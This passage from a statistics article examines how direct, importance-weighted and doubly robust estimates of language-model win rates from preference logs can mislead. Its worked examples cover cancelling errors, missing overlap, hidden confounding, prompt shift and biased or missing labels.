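| Roles reversed | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | −1.6 | 2.8 |
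| Tan's variant | 2.5 | 18 | −2.5 | −5.0 | −20.5 |

In the original design, regression is nearly right, but the gap makes it look 4.5 too high. With the roles reversed, the weighted estimate has the larger gap, although it is the most accurate of the three. Normalising the weights raises the weighted estimate's error to 3.9 but shrinks its gap to about −0.6. The same data and the same two models can therefore lead to a diagnosis of either component, depending on this routine choice.

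Robins and colleagues treated disagreement between estimates as a warning. They called their grid of doubly robust estimates an informal sensitivity analysis because it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of models. If one model of each kind is right, every estimate that uses either of them should converge to the same value, which is a stricter requirement than agreement for each model separately. But they didn't apply the grid to the disputed simulation, and they doubted that analysts could usually tell from data with such variable weights which estimator to trust. A grid also can't reveal a fault that all its models share, such as a missing variable.

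In a further reply, *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied having picked a favourable example, saying they had fixed its main features in advance and had expected the doubly robust methods to perform best. They explained that regression did so well because the model predicted too little in the middle of its range and too much at both ends, and these errors nearly cancelled among the people with missing outcomes. With the roles reversed, the errors did not cancel because the model predicted too much across the whole range.

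In the reversed version, the problem was visible in a plot of the outcome model's residuals against the fitted chance of responding. Adding four terms to the regression to fit the curve in that plot cut its mean error with 1,000 people from 4.97 to 2.40. Its mean squared error fell to 7.66, lower than that of any doubly robust method Robins and colleagues had reported.

The same plot works for preference data. The analyst puts the response with the larger weight first in each pair and plots Z − ĝ12 against the difference in weights. For a correct, swap-consistent preference model, the curve is flat at zero. The reward-side gap is a weighted average of this curve, so it can be zero even when the curve is not.

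### When DR has the smaller bias

Waernbaum and Pazzagli (2017), in *Model Misspecification and Bias for Inverse Probability Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators*, replaced simulations with algebra. Let m be the true average outcome for people with given characteristics, m̂ the fitted one, and u the true chance of being observed divided by the fitted chance, minus 1. In large samples, the bias of the weighted estimate is E[u·m] and the bias of DR is E[u·(m − m̂)]. They prove that DR can have the smaller bias only if

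| E[u·m̂] | < 2 · | E[u·m] |,

and that it does if the two averages also have the same sign.

For win rates, E[u·m] corresponds to the error of IS, and E[u·m̂] to the negative of the policy-side gap. DR therefore beats IS exactly when adding the gap moves IS toward the truth by less than twice its distance from the truth. The same rule applies to DM and the reward-side gap, a comparison that Waernbaum and Pazzagli don't make. In Kang and Schafer's design, the correction moved regression away from the truth. In Tan's variant, it moved regression in the right direction but twice as far as necessary, so DR was no better than regression.

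If the weights are normalised, DR is less biased than the weighted estimate only if E[u·m̂] falls within an interval around E[u·m]. The interval narrows as the correlation between the weight errors and the outcome weakens, so DR then needs a more accurate outcome model. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the true effect was 5.94 and the biases were −0.16 for the plain weighted estimate, 0.05 for the normalised one and −0.02 for DR. But in one of its three simulation designs, the normalised weighted estimate had the smallest bias. An analyst can't check the condition from the log, because E[u·m] depends on the true outcomes and the true weights.

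### Responses the reference policy never writes

Missing overlap can produce a policy-side gap even when π̂_ref is exactly right. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the bias of a weighted estimate is then the negative of the expected reward from actions the logging policy never takes. More data doesn't reduce this bias, which is separate from the extra noise in the coverage bound.

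Suppose the target policy writes A 60% of the time, B 20% and a new response, C, 20%. The reference policy writes A and B equally often and never writes C. People prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons, and prefer C to either of them in only 30%. The true win rate is 0.50. With correct weights, the estimates are:

| Preference model | DM | IS | DR | DR − DM | DR − IS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
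| Right about everything | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Predicts that C wins 80% of the time | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 |

The first row is a false alarm, since neither component is wrong. In the second row, the preference model badly overrates C, but the pattern wrongly suggests that the fault is in the reference policy instead. The reward-side gap can't detect the error because no logged pair contains C. This could easily happen after training against a reward model, since training favours whatever that model overrates.

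IS counts the missing responses as losses, so missing overlap alone makes the policy-side gap equal to the share of missing responses times their predicted win rate. That product can't be negative, so missing overlap alone can't explain a clearly negative gap.

The analyst can also compute the size of the missing share, which Sachdeva and colleagues call the support divergence. With correct weights, it equals 1 minus the average weight, which is 0.8 here. A wrong π̂_ref can also lower the average, so the analyst should recompute DM with a value of zero for every new response that π̂_ref could never produce. In the example, DM falls to 0.44 and the gap closes, so π̂_ref is not at fault. The analyst still needs labels on C to check whether the preference model is right about it.

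A language model that samples from all its tokens gives almost every response some probability, but a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a log of 10,000 pairs. Sampling settings can also make the probability of some responses exactly zero. For example, a reference policy that always chooses the most likely token would cover only one response per prompt. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) considers a similar case, in which a system always ranks three items in the same order and so leaves no data on the other five possible orders. It describes the resulting bias as severe.

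Coverage is harder to achieve if the team wants a win rate against an opponent other than the reference policy. The weight for each pair is then a product of two ratios, one for each response, as in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026). If the log covers 80% of the target policy's responses and, independently, 80% of the opponent's, it covers 64% of their comparisons.

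### Errors that cancel for one target policy

Opposite errors can cancel in the reward-side gap, just as they can in an audit with fresh labels. Suppose the reference policy writes long, medium and short answers equally often. The preference model overrates the longer answer by 10 points when the lengths are adjacent and by 20 points when a long answer meets a short one. Against the reference policy, it then makes long answers look 10 points too good, short answers 10 points too bad, and medium ones exactly right. With correct weights, the gap depends on the target policy's mix of lengths:

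| Long | Medium | Short | Reward-side gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | −0.08 |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.06 |

A team that tested only the first policy would find no fault, however many labels it had.

The policy-side gap can vanish in the same way. In the two-response example with π̂_ref(A) wrongly set to 0.4, the gap is −0.107 for a target policy that writes A 80% of the time, but zero for one that writes A about 31% of the time.

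The remedy is to compute the gaps for several target policies on the same records. These can include checkpoints from different stages of training and copies of the model instructed to be brief, detailed or cautious. The extra reward-side tests need no new text or labels, but the policy-side tests need new responses from every policy.

The analyst can test the policies together by applying Hausman's test for several quantities to their gaps, with a covariance matrix clustered by prompt. With three policies, the 5% threshold is 7.81.

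The policies should differ in kind. If one policy is a mixture of two others, its gap is the same mixture of their gaps, so it adds no information and makes the covariance matrix impossible to invert. The reference policy is useless as a target for testing ĝ, because its correct weights are all 1 and its reward-side gap is always zero. Repeating the test as training continues is also worthwhile, because a model whose errors cancel for an early checkpoint may be badly wrong for a later one.

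### Hidden influences on the log

The three estimates can also agree and all be wrong. This happens in off-policy evaluation when something the log doesn't record influenced both the past policy's choices and the outcomes, a problem called unobserved confounding. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) sorts existing estimators into the direct, weighted and combined types and states that none of them can handle this problem.

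Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, give a simple example. A niche item always pleases one group of users and never pleases anyone else, while a popular item pleases 70% of both groups. Suppose the niche group is 30% of users, and the system shows each group its better item 90% of the time. The log doesn't record which group a user belongs to.

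Showing everyone the niche item would please 30% of users. But 27 of every 34 users who saw it belong to the niche group, so its average reward in the log is 0.79, and DM based on that average gives the same value. IS also gives 0.79 if the analyst estimates the system's probabilities from how often it showed each item. DR does too, because the prediction errors average zero for each item. Every gap is zero, and all three estimates favour the niche item over the popular one, whose value is 0.70.

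Jeunen and London simulated two million records and found that the weighted estimate failed badly unless the system chose its items almost at random. They also proved that the average weight is 1 for any target policy in this situation, so the check on the average weight passes as well.

Something similar could happen with a personalised assistant. Suppose half the users prefer A to B 90% of the time, and the other half prefer B to A 90% of the time. The assistant has access to each user's group and writes A 50% of the time for the first group and 10% for the second, but the log omits the group. A new policy that always writes A would have a win rate of 0.42 against the assistant. A preference model fitted to the log is perfectly calibrated on it, yet DM and DR both estimate the win rate at 0.63, and IS estimates it at 0.61. The reward-side gap is zero, and the policy-side gap is 0.025, far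 smaller than the 0.21 error in DM and DR. An analyst would need about 6,600 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the policy-side gap.

Pairs offer one extra check, because a hidden influence makes the two responses in a pair more alike than independent draws would be. In this example, 66% of pairs contain two copies of the same response, compared with 58% if the draws were independent. With real text, the analyst can check whether responses within a pair are more similar than responses from different pairs for the same prompt. About 45 new comparisons by a random sample of users would also be enough to detect the error in DM.

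If fresh data are unavailable, the analyst can calculate how wrong the estimate might be. In the recommendation example, 34% of users saw the niche item, and the log doesn't show how the other 66% would have reacted. The item's true value could therefore be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.93. For the popular item, the range is 0.46 to 0.80. The ranges overlap, so the analyst can't tell from the log alone which item is better.

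Such wide ranges are rarely useful for choosing a policy. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) narrows them by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced past decisions. The analyst finds the worst result consistent with the limit, then relaxes the limit until the preferred policy no longer looks better. The paper's motivating case is sepsis treatment, where doctors may act on conditions missing from the patient's record. It shows that even slight confounding can cause a large bias if it affects every decision in a long sequence. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives an efficient estimator for the tightest possible bound and uses it to choose policies that are robust to the assumed confounding.

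### Prompts, labels and missing judgements

All three estimates average over the logged prompts. Suppose 80% of these prompts are casual conversation and 20% are about coding, but the proportions are reversed among the prompts from the product's users. If the target policy wins 60% of comparisons on conversation and 40% on coding, the estimates all converge to 56%, while the win rate in use is 44%.

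The analyst can check for this by comparing logged prompts with recent ones from users and computing the estimates separately by topic. DM can run directly on the users' prompts. For the other two, the analyst also has to reweight the records, by 0.25 for conversation and 4 for coding. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) describes doubly robust methods for the equivalent problem in medicine, where patients in a trial differ from those who will receive the treatment. It warns that these methods can do worse than a flawed outcome model alone if the weights vary greatly.

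Matching topics may not be enough. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that users' unstated aims can influence both their prompts and their feedback. For example, people who ask for code might also prefer short answers, so a model could learn that coding answers should be short when the preference really belongs to those users. The paper suggests asking people to explain their choices and recommends controlled data collection instead of passive logging.

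The labels may also measure the wrong thing. If hurried annotators prefer the target policy's answers 56% of the time, but experts who check the facts prefer them 45% of the time, all three estimates will converge to 0.56. More labels from the same annotators won't help, even on fresh responses. The team has to have a random sample of the pairs relabeled by people who can judge what it cares about, and compare their choices with the original labels.

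Finally, annotators may not label every pair they see. In the two-response example, suppose those who would have chosen B over A skip the comparison half the time. A then wins 82% of the labelled comparisons, although 70% of people prefer it. If the preference model is fitted to those labels and π̂_ref is correct, DM and DR are both 0.597 and IS is 0.589, while the true win rate is 0.56. DM and DR agree, and IS differs from them by only 0.008, so the gaps give little sign that all three estimates are too high.

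To detect skipping that depends on what the answer would have been, the team has to keep a record of the skipped pairs. A large difference in skipping rates between kinds of pair is a warning, but equal rates don't rule it out. A more reliable check is to require an answer for a random sample of pairs and see whether the preferences in that sample match those in the rest of the data.
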